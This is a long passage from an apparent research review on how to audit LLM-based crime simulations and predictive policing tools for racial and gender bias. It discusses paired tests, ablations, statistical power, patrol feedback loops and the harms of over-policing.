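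Earlier hiring audits disagreed. Some found that models favoured women and minorities, others found that they penalised minority applicants, and one found both. Weak effects that depend on the wording would produce such mixed results. The newest models may also be fairer when only a name signals race. These findings don't settle whether models are biased in crime-related cases, where stereotypes are stronger and the tests so far are older and smaller.

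The role assigned to a model can also matter. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models simulate jurors with different political views across 432,000 decisions and found that a juror's ideology strongly affected the severity of the verdict. If a test assigns no such role, the model answers from its own viewpoint, and the result may not hold for other viewpoints.

### A name also signals class

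Changing a name from Emily to Lakisha may signal a difference in social status as well as race. Morla and colleagues showed the 30 names from their test to ten volunteers, who identified the intended race every time. The volunteers also associated Black-coded names with lower social status in 56% of ratings, and White-coded names in none. They judged Hispanic-coded names to be those of foreigners in 95% of ratings. If a model convicted Jamal more often than Greg, the difference could therefore come from an association between the name Jamal and poverty.

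Names can suggest class as well as race. A tester can reduce this problem by choosing names that people associate with the same class, or by stating the same income and job in both versions. Labeling a man "Black" avoids the connotations of particular names, but a model may still guess his income from his race.

Auditors can also accept that names signal class as well as race and test them anyway. A man named Jamal is affected by everything employers and police infer from his name, and the harm to him is the same whichever inference caused it. This is a good argument for testing names when the system will handle real ones, as a hiring tool does. It is less useful to someone building a simulation, who has to decide whether to remove race, add income or do both.

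The social class that names suggest can't explain every result. In the four sets of hiring decisions where Morla and colleagues found a significant effect, White men's names received the lowest scores, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. A preference for higher-status names would have put them nearer the top.

### Whether race can change on its own

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann raised a more basic objection to paired tests in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). Such tests change a person's race and hold everything else about them constant. She argues that race is a social category, made up partly of the things held constant, such as where people live and how institutions treat them. She and the philosopher Lily Hu made a similar argument about sex in 2020.

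Two profiles that differ only in race can describe people in quite different situations. For example, a tester might change "Black" to "White" in the profile of a Black man with two thefts on his record and an address on the South Side of Chicago. Few White people live on many of the blocks there, and if police watch Black men more closely, two recorded thefts may represent less stealing by the Black man than by the White one. A model that gave the same answer for both men would pass the test, though it might be wrong to treat them alike.

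Some social scientists treat race as many things at once and study the parts that can change, as Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (2016). A researcher can vary a name, a dialect or a neighbourhood separately and report the effect of each, without claiming to have found the effect of race. Morla and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their test changes a "surface proxy" for how people perceive someone's race.

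This reply works especially well for language models because a model's only input is a prompt, and a tester can replace "Black" with "White" and leave every other character unchanged. The effect of that word on the output is well defined and measurable.

Kohler-Hausmann's objection still applies when interpreting the result. A difference of zero shows that the word had no effect in that prompt, but not that the model treats Black and White people fairly. Some signals also can't be changed separately, even in principle. Jain and colleagues point out that nobody could change how White a neighbourhood looks in a video without also changing how rich it looks.

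### Judging a person and deciding as one

In all the crime-related tests, the model assesses someone else, as a juror, a judge, a dispatcher or an adviser to a householder. These roles come with rules about fairness, and the training text is full of arguments that a juror should ignore race, but there is no such rule about what a character in a story does next. A model that treats Black and White defendants alike could still, when it plays a man beside an unlocked car, have him steal the car more or less often if he is Black than if he is White.

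CrimeMind's criminologist falls between judging an offender and deciding as one, since he only predicts what the offender will do. In *Law in Silico* the model decides as the person, and the runs with and without immigrant status come closest to a paired test of an offender's choice, but they do not vary race. None of the juror, sentencing, dispatch, doorbell or dialect studies put the model in the offender's place. Checking for bias in that role would take a paired test inside a running simulation.

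## What developers of crime simulations have checked, and what a full audit would need

Zeng and colleagues do not report a paired test on CrimeMind's offenders. Near the end of their paper, they acknowledge that language models may inherit biases from training data and that these biases may affect decisions about sensitive behaviour like crime, but they don't mention race or gender there. Their ethics statement covers privacy and copyright, and their broader impacts statement lists only benefits.

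### What the criminologist role can fix

They use the criminologist role at the start of the prompt to discourage imitation of unethical behaviour. They call this imperfect and suggest further training on ethically aligned data.

A model told to play a robber may refuse or overdo the part. Casting it as a criminologist helps with this problem, because it can answer "true" without playing a criminal. But the role doesn't change what the model has learned to associate with the word "Black". The prompt still states the offender's race and tells the criminologist to judge motivation from the offender's attributes, including race.

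The role might even strengthen the association. Criminologists write a lot about differences in crime rates between groups, so a model asked to sound like one may draw on those differences. But it may also have learned criminologists' warnings against judging a man by his group's arrest rate. Zeng and colleagues don't compare the criminologist with any other role, so nobody knows which tendency is stronger or how much the role reduces imitation.

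### What the ablations removed

An ablation reruns a system with one component removed to see what that component contributed. Zeng and colleagues ran five ablations in Chicago. They report HR@1.0, the hit rate described earlier, and HR@2.0, which allows the simulation twice as many predictions. The predictions counted in HR@2.0 cover 40% of the city's block groups, so random predictions would score about 0.40.

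| What they removed | HR@1.0 | HR@2.0 | Divergence from recorded crime (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5221 | 0.7157 | 0.0838 |
| Routine activity theory | 0.3644 | 0.6222 | 0.0754 |
| All information about the area | 0.3925 | 0.6495 | 0.1302 |
| Safety score only | 0.4652 | 0.6957 | 0.1603 |
| Street description only | 0.4820 | 0.7081 | 0.1286 |
| Area statistics only, such as demographics | 0.4980 | 0.7102 | 0.0945 |

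Removing the area statistics from CrimeMind barely changed its lenient hit rate. In a city with 200 real hotspots, the simulation would find about 142 instead of 143. These statistics describe the place where the offender is standing. The offender's own race and gender are in a different part of the prompt, and no reported run removes only those. The result therefore doesn't show that demographics hardly matter in CrimeMind.

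Zeng and colleagues may have removed race and gender by accident when they ran the simulation without routine activity theory. The original prompt lists both under motivation, one of the theory's three elements, and the paper doesn't include the prompt that replaced it. Even if the new prompt left out race, it also left out much else, so the fall in the hit rate wouldn't show what race contributed.

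Some of the differences may also be noise. Removing only the safety score made the simulated crime match the records less closely than removing all the area information, including the safety score. The inputs could interact unexpectedly, or two identical runs could differ by that much. One figure for each version is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

A hit rate doesn't show who committed the crimes, and a simulation can score well on it by copying uneven police records. To see the effect on groups, a tester needs the number of crimes broken down by offenders' race and gender. CrimeMind could easily count these, but Zeng and colleagues don't report them.

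They also missed a good opportunity to check how race affected the model's decisions. In one experiment they added a description of the August 2020 Black Lives Matter protests in Chicago to the prompt, and the hit rate for that month rose from 0.4257 to 0.4478. A prompt about protests over the policing of Black people could well change how a model treats a Black offender. The published results cover the map and the model's reasoning steps but aren't broken down by race.

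### Safety scores tuned to human ratings

Human prejudice can also enter through the street-safety scores. Ten annotators rated 100 Street View images on a three-point scale, ranking them three at a time from most to least safe. Zeng and colleagues used 70 of the images for tuning and kept the other 30 for evaluation. The tuning raised the scores' correlation with human ratings from 0.42 to 0.79. If the 0.79 was measured on the 30 evaluation images, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.60 to 0.90.

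The ten annotators agreed closely. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that reaches 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.9926, which implies an average correlation of about 0.93 between pairs of raters. But raters can also agree because they share a prejudice, such as feeling uneasy about a street because the people on it are Black. Zeng and colleagues don't say who the annotators were or whether any of them knew Chicago.

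The public scoring instructions tell the model to act as a Chicago resident trained in public safety and to score features such as lighting, graffiti, shop security and foot traffic from 1 to 5. They don't mention the race of people in the picture, but the model might still respond to it. Some of the criteria could be proxies for race. The lowest score for graffiti goes to "strong territorial markings", which suggests gangs, and the lowest score for buildings goes to dilapidated ones, which are more common in poor neighbourhoods.

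Every offender's prompt then includes the resulting score, on a scale where 0 means "suitable for crime", and a statement that a low score may encourage the motivation to offend. If annotators marked a street down out of prejudice, the prompt steers the model towards placing more crime there. Removing the score lowered HR@1.0 more than removing either of the other two kinds of area information. In a city with 200 hotspots, CrimeMind would find 104 with the score and about 93 without it.

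One defence is that offenders also choose streets by how they look, so a realistic simulation should include unfair impressions. This supports using the impressions of offenders rather than those of people who rate how safe a street feels, who may react to things that a robber would ignore.

Zeng and colleagues could test for a racial penalty with data they already have, by comparing each block group's image scores from before and after they tuned the instructions. If scores fell more in mostly Black block groups than in mostly White ones with similar buildings, income and crime, the tuning probably introduced the annotators' prejudice into the scores. If they fell equally, any bias in the original scores would remain, and detecting it would require a regression like the one Nguyen and Lin used for neighbourhood names.

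### Checks in other simulations

In *Law in Silico*, Wang and colleagues built switches that add or remove an agent's religion, nationality and social background. They built no switch for gender because it is part of the first sentence of every profile. They report crime rates for men and women, but no run with the words "male" and "female" removed from the profiles. Their only remark about possible bias concerns religion. The abstract of the 2026 version doesn't mention a bias test either.

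Some newer crime simulations do not use a language model to decide whether a person offends. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026) describes a rule-based model of Bolivia in which no sex, ethnicity or poverty category "mechanically makes a person an offender". A reviewer can check this claim against the rules, whereas a developer using a language model could not guarantee it from the prompt alone. The claim rules out only a direct effect, however, because the simulated people also inherit education, poverty and other traits from survey respondents, and any of these could be a proxy.

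*Kierston & KierstonBench* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) simulates about 125,000 residents of Allentown, Pennsylvania, to test how well language models investigate crimes. An ordinary program simulates the residents' lives, and their race comes from census survey records. In one staged shooting, a script picks the gunman from residents aged 18 to 50 who live within two kilometres, own a handgun and have at least one criminal case. Race is not a criterion, though home address and criminal cases could be proxies for it.

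Sixteen models searched the simulated phone, bank and court records. None identified the perpetrator in any of the five tasks that asked for a suspect, and some named other residents because they owned guns or had criminal records. Semenov and Dorofeev know every resident's race, so they could count how many people of each race were wrongly named. Their ethics discussion covers surveillance and privacy but doesn't include such a count. They ran each task only once per model, so they would need many more runs to draw firm conclusions from one.

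*CityReal* (2026), a simulation of everyday urban life, lists the language model, the creation of the agents and the calibration data as possible sources of demographic bias. An audit of a crime simulation has to examine all three, but most of the tests described so far examine only the language model.

### A method borrowed from everyday decisions

The atlas of biased everyday decisions by Alexander and colleagues offers a method that a crime audit could adapt. Its measure of disparity between groups of personas is

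DPD = max r_g − min r_g

where r_g is the share of group g that chose a given action. Chance alone can make this number large. With six racial groups of 20 personas and a true rate of 50% in all of them, the highest and lowest groups would differ by about 0.28 on average. Alexander and colleagues therefore compared each gap with what chance would produce if every group had the same rate.

They also checked whether a scenario's wording revealed the trait they were testing. Two researchers read each scenario without knowing whether it was about race, gender or politics, and tried to guess. The team excluded 26 scenarios as a result. They would reject a choice between "exploring international foods" and "browsing local products", for example, because it could link race with foreignness. A crime audit needs this check even more, because a scene set on a gang's corner may suggest the offender's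 race before the model reaches the profile.

The atlas also includes a simple test for flattening. In 48.6% of the scenarios, all 20 personas in at least one group made the same choice. When the team reran 306 scenarios on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups came out in the same order more than 90% of the time, so these patterns are not specific to one model.

A tester could adapt the method to crime by replacing the two reasonable actions with a legal and an illegal one. Twenty personas would be far too few, because at a 5% crime rate they would commit about one crime in total. The tester would also have to give every group the same biographies. A language model wrote the atlas's personas separately for each group, so a gap could come from either the group label or the biography. The tester would also need to fix the scenarios in advance, because the atlas kept only those that produced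 disparities.

In the second half of the project, 500 people judged which cases most deserved a review. Individually they agreed barely more often than chance (52.9%), but overall they favoured cases in which everyone in a group had behaved identically. Some participants accepted differences that matched their own stereotypes. One called it "delusional" to think that a significant group of Latino Americans would seek help from the police. Crowds can point out cases that developers overlook, but they are poor judges of whether a racial gap in simulated robbery is realistic.

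### How many decisions an audit needs

Suppose that at each step a simulated White man has a 5% chance of committing a crime and an otherwise identical Black man has a 6% chance. Over 50 steps, the White man would commit 2.5 crimes on average and the Black man 3. In a run with 500 of each, White men would commit about 1,250 crimes and Black men about 1,500.

A gap of one percentage point is hard to detect in single decisions, though. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent cases needed in each group is

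n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

= 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) / 0.0001 ≈ 8,150

With 500 cases per group, a tester would find the gap only about one time in ten. A small test that finds no significant difference is therefore very weak evidence that a simulation treats the groups alike.

A full CrimeMind run has at least 50,000 decisions, but they come from 1,000 offenders making 50 each, and an offender's decisions will tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.1, 25,000 decisions per group contain as much information as about 4,200 independent ones (25,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.1)).

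CrimeMind's offenders may commit crimes more often than in this example, in which case an audit would need fewer cases. Zeng and colleagues report 7,926 crimes in a Dallas simulation without the new policing plan. If that run had the usual 1,000 offenders and 50 steps, the model chose crime in about 16% of decisions. The same relative gap would then be 16% against 19.2%, and about 2,200 cases per group would be enough to detect it.

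A paired test can also reduce the number of pairs needed. McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the answer changes, and checks whether the changes go in one direction more often than the other. Suppose the model predicts a crime for only the Black offender in 12 of 1,000 pairs and for only the White offender in 2. The gap is again one percentage point, but the tester needs only about 1,100 pairs to detect it. This reduction depends on the model answering consistently within pairs. If its two answers varied independently, the tester would need about 8,150 pairs, no fewer than without the paired test.

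In CrimeMind, the model gives its answer before its reason, so a tester running an open model such as Qwen2.5-7B could read the probability of "true" directly. The tester could then see a change from 5% to 6% in a single pair, and would need more pairs only to measure how much the change varies between cases.

Some simulations already produce a number that an audit could use. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who break traffic rules in emergencies. At the start, the language model turns each persona into a threshold from 1 to 100, and the agent may break a rule only when the model rates the justification at least that high. A tester could change the race in a persona and compare the two thresholds. Any difference would matter a lot, because the threshold applies to all of that agent's later decisions.

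All of this would take little computing time for CrimeMind. Zeng and colleagues say a typical simulation takes about three hours, and 16,300 decisions are about a third of a run.

### Removing, swapping and shuffling the labels

The easiest way to start is to save every prompt from an ordinary run and replay them with small changes. CrimeMind's prompt gives each offender an ID that should not affect the answer, so changing the ID can serve as a control. If changing only the ID alters 2% of the answers, a race label that also alters 2%, in no consistent direction, probably has no effect.

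Next, the tester deletes the race and gender lines. The simulation still stores each offender's race and gender, so the tester can count crimes by group as before. If the gap between Black and White offenders shrinks, the labels produced part of it. Any remaining gap comes from differences in where the offenders go, their records and other proxies.

The tester then swaps the labels, as in any paired test, and tries every combination of race and gender, because a model given both may respond to only one of them.

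To see how the race and gender labels affect the simulated crime map, a tester can shuffle them at random among all the offenders, leaving addresses and records unchanged. The number of offenders with each combination of race and gender stays the same, as does the format of the prompts, but race is no longer correlated with neighbourhood.

In a hypothetical example, two districts have 100 offenders each, all of whom offend in their home district. One district's offenders are 90% Black and 10% White, and the other's are the reverse. If Black offenders have a 6% chance of offending at each step and White offenders have a 5% chance, the first district has 295 expected crimes over 50 steps and the second has 255. After shuffling, both have about 275, so the difference of 40 crimes comes entirely from the labels. Even if all the decisions were independent, that difference would typically vary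 by about 23 crimes from one run to the next, so the tester would have to average several runs.

Replaying prompts can't capture effects that build up during a run, for example through an offender's record. The tester should therefore also rerun the whole simulation, both with the labels removed and with them shuffled. CrimeMind's citizens and offenders move by a conventional rule, so reusing the same random numbers could send them along the same routes in every run.

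### Testing proxies

After removing the race and gender lines, the tester can change possible proxies one at a time. One test would move an offender's home from the South Side to a North Side block group with the same poverty rate. Others would replace a neighbourhood name with a number, or restore the safety score from before the tuning. The effect of a longer criminal record is harder to interpret, because the record is a proxy for race where policing is unequal and also a legitimate reason to predict another crime.

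Testers who choose the proxies themselves can find only the ones they think of. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by having a language model read a sample of cases and suggest features that might affect the decision. A program then writes versions of each case with more and less of a feature, compares the answers using McNemar's test, and applies a stricter significance threshold to allow for the number of features. In tests on hiring, loans and university admissions, it found effects of race and gender, as well as less obvious ones such as Spanish fluency and formal writing.

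In CrimeMind, such a program might suggest testing the description of the block group or the mayor's party. Its suggestions would still come from a language model, which could overlook the same things people do.

### Reading the stated reasons

If a model writes that an offender is likely to steal because he is Black, the tester has found a problem, but a tester learns very little from a reason that doesn't mention race. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for features that significantly changed a model's decisions but that it cited in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed. In hiring, seven models showed such effects for race and gender, ranging from 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points. All the effects favoured Black applicants or women, which is another reason to test for bias in both directions.

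In their loan example, adding one sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. In one version the model described the applicant's debt as an insurmountable concern, and in the other it wrote that good credit outweighed the same debt. Neither answer cited religion. An audit of a crime simulation would need to look for the same pattern, since a model could give an offender's earlier thefts more or less weight depending on race or gender without mentioning either.

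It therefore makes sense to read the reasons in pairs, concentrating on pairs where the answer changed. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), which studies gender bias, provides some useful categories for coding them, including generalised claims about a group and reasoning that contradicts the final answer. A crime audit would have to add race, and a category for pairs in which the model interprets the same fact differently. As far as the text allows, coders should not know which offender each set of reasons is about.

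This check is harder in *Law in Silico* because the prompt forbids explanations. A tester could ask for them, but writing an explanation first may change the model's answers.

### Comparing maps

Even a thorough test of single decisions can't show which neighbourhoods end up with more simulated crime. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) describes experiments, including one on residential segregation, that add one rule to a simulated world and measure how the collective outcome changes. A crime audit can test the effect of race labels in a similar way. The tester runs the city simulation several times with the real labels and several times with shuffled ones, then checks whether the crime maps differ more between the two sets than within each set.

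The most direct measure is the share of simulated crime in mostly Black block groups. The tester should also compare the lists of hotspots, because two maps with the same hit rate can mark very different places. In a city with 200 real hotspots, two versions of CrimeMind could each find 104 of them and have only eight in common.

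## How a simulation can harm communities that are policed

A police commander planning patrols would send officers to largely different streets depending on which of those two maps they used. If race labels caused the difference, a language model's association between Black men and robbery would affect which residents see more police. Officers would then stop and arrest people on the streets they patrolled, the arrests would enter the crime records, and developers could use the new records to adjust the simulation.

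The evidence for these steps is very uneven:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A race label changes simulated offenders' decisions | Nobody has reported testing this in CrimeMind. In *Law in Silico*, an immigrant label changed how often people stole. |
| The changed decisions move the hotspots | Conjecture, although it is likely if the label has an effect and offenders' race varies by neighbourhood. |
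| Police plan patrols from the map | Police have done this with other forecasting software. With CrimeMind, the only reported case is inside the simulation. |
| The patrols lead to more stops and arrests | Documented for lists of high-risk people, less clear for maps. |
| The arrests change the crime records | Well established for offences that officers find themselves, such as drug possession. |
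| Developers recalibrate on the new records | Routine for forecasting software, conjecture for simulations that use language models. |

### What the Dallas test counted

In one of CrimeMind's policy tests, Zeng and colleagues modelled a plan that the mayor of Dallas introduced in 2020, which moved police to high-crime areas and targeted repeat offenders. Under the simulated plan, officers go to the block groups with the most simulated crime instead of patrolling at random, and the program arrests the ten most active offenders at each step.

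Total crime fell by 34%, from 7,926 offences to 5,218. It fell by 49% in hotspots and also fell by 18% elsewhere, even though the plan drew patrols towards the hotspots. The arrests probably explain much of this. If the run had the usual 1,000 offenders and 50 steps, and the police released nobody, they arrested 500 people, half the offenders. On average, about 755 would have been at large, so crime would have fallen by about a quarter even if the police had picked offenders at random and the patrols had deterred no one. Zeng and colleagues don't report separate runs for patrols and arrests.

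The paper reports the number of crimes, the share that occurred in hotspots and the fit with later police records. The fit improved, but the paper does not report stops, wrongful arrests or a breakdown of arrests by race. The simulation could hardly have produced a wrongful arrest, because the program tracks exactly how many crimes each offender has committed and arrests only offenders. Real police have to work from suspicion, and some of the people they stop have done nothing.

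Arresting the most active offenders could also magnify a small effect of the race label. In the earlier invented example, Black offenders have a 6% chance of committing a crime at each step and White offenders have a 5% chance. With 500 of each and no arrests, Black offenders commit 20% more crimes over 50 steps. But about 14 Black offenders and 6 White offenders commit seven or more crimes, so a list of the most active would be about 70% Black. Arresting people at every step would magnify the difference less, because early in the run most offenders have committed one crime or none.

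### Protest as a cause of crime

In the other policy test, Zeng and colleagues added the August 2020 Black Lives Matter protests to the prompt, emphasizing social tension. They describe the protests as an external shock and report that violent crime surged in Chicago at the time. With this addition, the simulation did slightly better at finding hotspots that were new that month, and agreement rose from 0.4902 to 0.5490. That would fit a rise from 25 to 28 out of 51 new hotspots.

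The Chicago test changed what the model read about the situation, but Zeng and colleagues don't describe any change in the number of police or how they behaved. Crime can rise around protests because of what police do. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) gives two common explanations for the rise in crime in Baltimore in 2015, after Freddie Gray, a 25-year-old Black man, died of injuries he suffered in police custody. One is that police pulled back and made fewer arrests, and the other is that some people took advantage of the unrest to loot. The Chicago test could represent only the second, so the extra crime in it comes from offenders' response to a protest about policing.

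The improvement could also come partly from memorized news reports. Looters broke into shops in central Chicago in August 2020, and the language model's training text probably included reports about the looting.

A police force could run a similar test before a planned march. If the model associates protests by Black residents with crime, the map would show more predicted crime along the route, and the force might send extra officers to a peaceful demonstration. A commander couldn't tell from the map whether the model had predicted looting from evidence or from a stereotype. This scenario is conjecture.

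### How patrols change the records

Research on feedback from patrols began with forecasting software, which predicts crime from past records without simulating offenders. PredPol, once the most widely used program of this kind in the United States, borrowed a model of earthquake aftershocks. It estimates the crime rate in area r at time t as

λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μᵣ is the area's background rate and tᵢ is the time of each earlier incident there. The number θ sets how strongly one incident raises the expected rate of later ones, and ω sets how quickly that effect fades.

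The Markup (2021), a news organisation, audited PredPol's predictions and found that they fell more heavily on low-income, Black and Latino areas, even though the formula does not include race. The company said that leaving race out "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" found with other systems.

In a 2016 study, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes that police had recorded in Oakland, California, and compared the results with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a health survey and census data. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Lum's summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, explains that drug use was spread across the city while recorded drug crime was concentrated in a few neighbourhoods. The algorithm would have sent patrols almost exclusively to poorer neighbourhoods with many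 minority residents. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of White residents.

Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. When they added these extra crimes to the records, the algorithm increasingly predicted that most crime would occur in the places it had already chosen. Oakland's police never used the predictions, and the comparison assumes that people commit drug crimes where they live, which may not be true of street dealers.

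Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) explained the loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, using an urn with balls of two colours, one for each of two areas. Each day the police draw a ball, send their one officer to the area its colour represents, and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police also add another ball of that colour, which makes future visits to that area more likely.

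Suppose officers find a crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send 47.6% of them to A. In the urn model, A's share eventually falls to zero, because each discovery in B makes further visits to B more likely while police learn less and less about A.

Crimes that residents report can prevent this, since people report them whether or not an officer is nearby. Let w_d be the weight of crimes that officers discover and w_r the weight of crimes that residents report, with w_d + w_r = 1. The discovery rates are d_A and d_B, and the reporting rates are r_A and r_B. A's long-run share of patrols is then

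x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − sκ]

where s = r_A/(r_A + r_B) is A's share of the reports, and κ = w_r(r_A + r_B) / [w_d(d_B − d_A)] compares the reports with the difference in discoveries. If reporting rates are also 10% and 11%, and reports have half of the weight, A gets 46.4% of patrols, close to its fair share. It gets 37.6% if reports have a tenth of the weight and 9% if they have a hundredth. The loop is therefore a greater danger with drug possession, which nobody may report, than with car theft.

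A biased simulation could enter this loop by providing the first crime predictions. In Ensign and colleagues' model, patrols don't converge to an equal split even when crime is equal in the two areas. A's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution that depends on the starting numbers of balls. If a simulation with a racial stereotype predicted 60 crimes in A and 40 in B, and police started with those numbers, A would end up with about 60% of patrols, give or take 5 percentage points. The error would still affect patrols years later, even if police stopped using the simulation after the first day.

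Nobody has tested this feedback loop with a language model. It would be less clear-cut in a real city than in the urn model, which has one officer and two areas, and in which patrols don't deter crime. Ensign and colleagues also show how to break the loop by giving less weight to crimes discovered in places where police were already likely to go.

The simulated patrols in Dallas could not have revealed a loop of this kind, because they followed all simulated crimes, whether or not an officer recorded them. Sending more police to an area therefore couldn't make its crime look higher.

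### Patrols in Baltimore and Chicago

Two studies from 2026 test patrol algorithms on data from real cities. They take crimes from police records and simulate where officers go and what they detect. Neither study uses a language model or simulates offenders' decisions.

Semsar and colleagues replayed 300 days of recorded crime in Baltimore, starting in January 2019. Each day an algorithm placed 40 or 400 officers, and k officers in a neighbourhood detected each crime there with probability 1 − 0.5^k. The algorithm then added the detected crimes to its data. In half of the settings, it also received a random 40% of all crimes, to represent reports by residents. They compared PredPol with two versions of ordinary hotspot mapping, one based on a month of records and the other on a longer history.

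PredPol detected the most crime in seven of the eight settings. In six, it also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in the ratio of police to crime. But its patrols became more unequally distributed across neighbourhoods over time in all eight settings. The same happened in six settings with the one-month map and in three with the longer one. A city that tested the algorithms for a few weeks might choose PredPol and find after several years that it had become the least fair.

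The direction of the racial bias depended on the type of crime. When PredPol used records of all crimes, its patrols moved towards White neighbourhoods in most settings. Semsar and colleagues call a neighbourhood over-policed if its share of police exceeds its share of crime. By that measure, White neighbourhoods such as Canton and Mount Vernon made up all but two of those that PredPol most often over-policed. When the algorithms used only records of aggravated assaults, the neighbourhoods most often over-policed were all Black except Downtown.

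This is good evidence that feedback doesn't always direct police to Black neighbourhoods, but weaker evidence that White residents would bear the greater burden. Semsar and colleagues note that Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most simulations. They also treat recorded crime as all crime. If Baltimore's police record a larger share of the crime in Black neighbourhoods than elsewhere, allocating patrols in proportion to recorded crime already sends too many officers there.

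*Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing* (Barman and Barman, 2026) used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks in which one produces artificial examples and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The GAN learned the locations of recorded crimes and produced 60 patrol positions. In the simulation, an officer within 700 feet of a crime detected it with probability 0.85. Barman and Barman assigned each crime to a racial group based on the neighbourhood's racial make-up, then divided the detection rate for Black residents by the rate for White residents.

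The average ratio was 0.95 in Baltimore in 2017, 0.08 in Baltimore in 2018 and 0.22 in Chicago in 2022. In the main results for Baltimore in 2019, the ratio was above 1 in ten of eleven months. But two other analyses of that year, also with 60 officers, gave ratios of 0.08 and 0.51, so it is unclear which group's crimes the police were more likely to detect. It is also unclear whether a low ratio is good or bad for Black residents, because it could mean fewer arrests or that police miss the crimes that harm them.

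Barman and Barman then tried to correct the 2019 data by replacing 30% of the incidents with artificial ones drawn equally from each racial group. The ratio went from 0.51 to 3.11, reversing the disparity. They attribute this to the fixed number of officers, since a patrol added in one place has to come from another. A developer correcting a racial gap in a crime simulation could overshoot in the same way, so the corrected version also needs to be tested.

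We can learn little about feedback from their study because they retrained the network each month on real records, which the simulated patrols did not affect.

### From a prediction to a police stop

A patrol plan affects residents through what officers do when they arrive. Semsar and colleagues describe a randomised trial of the algorithm behind PredPol, in which researchers compared days when the algorithm chose the patrol areas with days when human analysts did. They found no significant racial difference in arrests. The trial suggests the algorithm was no worse than the analysts in the short term. However, both could have sent officers to the wrong places, and the trial didn't examine what happens when police use the algorithm for years.

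Lists of high-risk people are closer to the arrests in the Dallas test, and they have a worse history. *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the proceedings of a National Academies workshop, describes a Los Angeles programme called LASER. It assigned five points each to a violent crime on a person's record, gang affiliation, a previous arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation. This put too many people on the list, so the police added one point for every contact with an officer. Officers had instructions to find and stop the people with the most points, and each stop raised their score, with five stops adding as much as a violent crime.

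Chicago police listed 426 people they considered most at risk of involvement in a shooting. Over the following year, three of the city's 405 homicide victims were on the list. According to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, people on the list were more likely than others to be arrested but no less likely to be shot. In Pasco County, Florida, deputies repeatedly went, often at night, to the homes of people an algorithm had flagged, including children. The sheriff's office later admitted violating residents' constitutional rights.

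Police are also acting on the output of newer AI systems. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, reports that the US Border Patrol uses AI to flag vehicles for stops based on their driving patterns. In another case, an immigration officer testified that a raid had followed a lead from a targeting system, and that he did not know what evidence the system's recommendations were based on. An officer using a simulated crime map would know similarly little about the evidence behind it.

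### Police use of offender simulations

It is not known whether any police force uses a language model to simulate offenders. The systems that Laperruque describes analyse data about real people and vehicles. The opening summary of the Council on Criminal Justice's *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (2026) lists facial recognition, report writing and violence prediction among the current uses of AI, but not offender simulation. These accounts can't rule out an undisclosed trial. In Los Angeles, basic facts about prediction programmes came out only after years of lawsuits over public records.

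Some police departments use generative AI to write reports, as the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes. Errors or biases in these reports could enter the records that developers use to calibrate a simulation, even if the police never see the simulation's map.

The closest documented case of police involvement is CAREsim, the simulation of street violence in Hampton, Virginia, described earlier. Researchers built it with data from the city's police, but it uses rules rather than a language model.

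According to Dai, police analysts chose 20 people each month whom they considered high-risk. From April 2021, a person had to meet two of three criteria within the past ten years: two or more charges, a charge for a violent crime, and a charge for a property crime. Two shoplifting charges could therefore be enough. The researchers randomly assigned people to either the police's usual analysis or analysis with CAREsim. They studied 197 real cases between February and December 2021, 97 of them in the CAREsim group.

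Hampton's police withdrew in January 2022, so the researchers could not assess how the tool affected investigations. They moved the experiment into a simulated Hampton, with 240 invented high-risk people and several patrol strategies, including one that added eight undercover officers. The simulation's outcomes included crimes and arrests. The published data do not include what happened to the 97 real people as a result of the predictions.

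Gong and colleagues' 2021 risk formula leaves out race, but it includes the numbers of unemployed people, food stamp recipients and past crimes in the area, all of which can be proxies for race. It also counts the women nearby, but doesn't use the sex of the person whose risk it estimates. The later data include each simulated person's race, sex, police stops and risk score, but Dai's description leaves unclear whether race affected the score. *CARESim*, a paper on a later version, presents the tool as a way to evaluate policies and shows how patrol strategies affect the risk of violence. A police force could use it to evaluate policies without singling out any real person.

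### Who bears the burden of extra patrols

The best evidence on race and gender together comes from *Aggressive Policing and the Educational Performance of Minority Youth* (Joscha Legewie and Jeffrey Fagan, 2019), which examined a New York programme that sent large numbers of additional officers to high-crime areas. The test scores of Black boys who lived there fell, but the study found no clear effect on Black girls or Hispanic students. The programme closely parallels a patrol plan based on a hotspot map, since the police chose areas and the harm fell mainly on one group within them.

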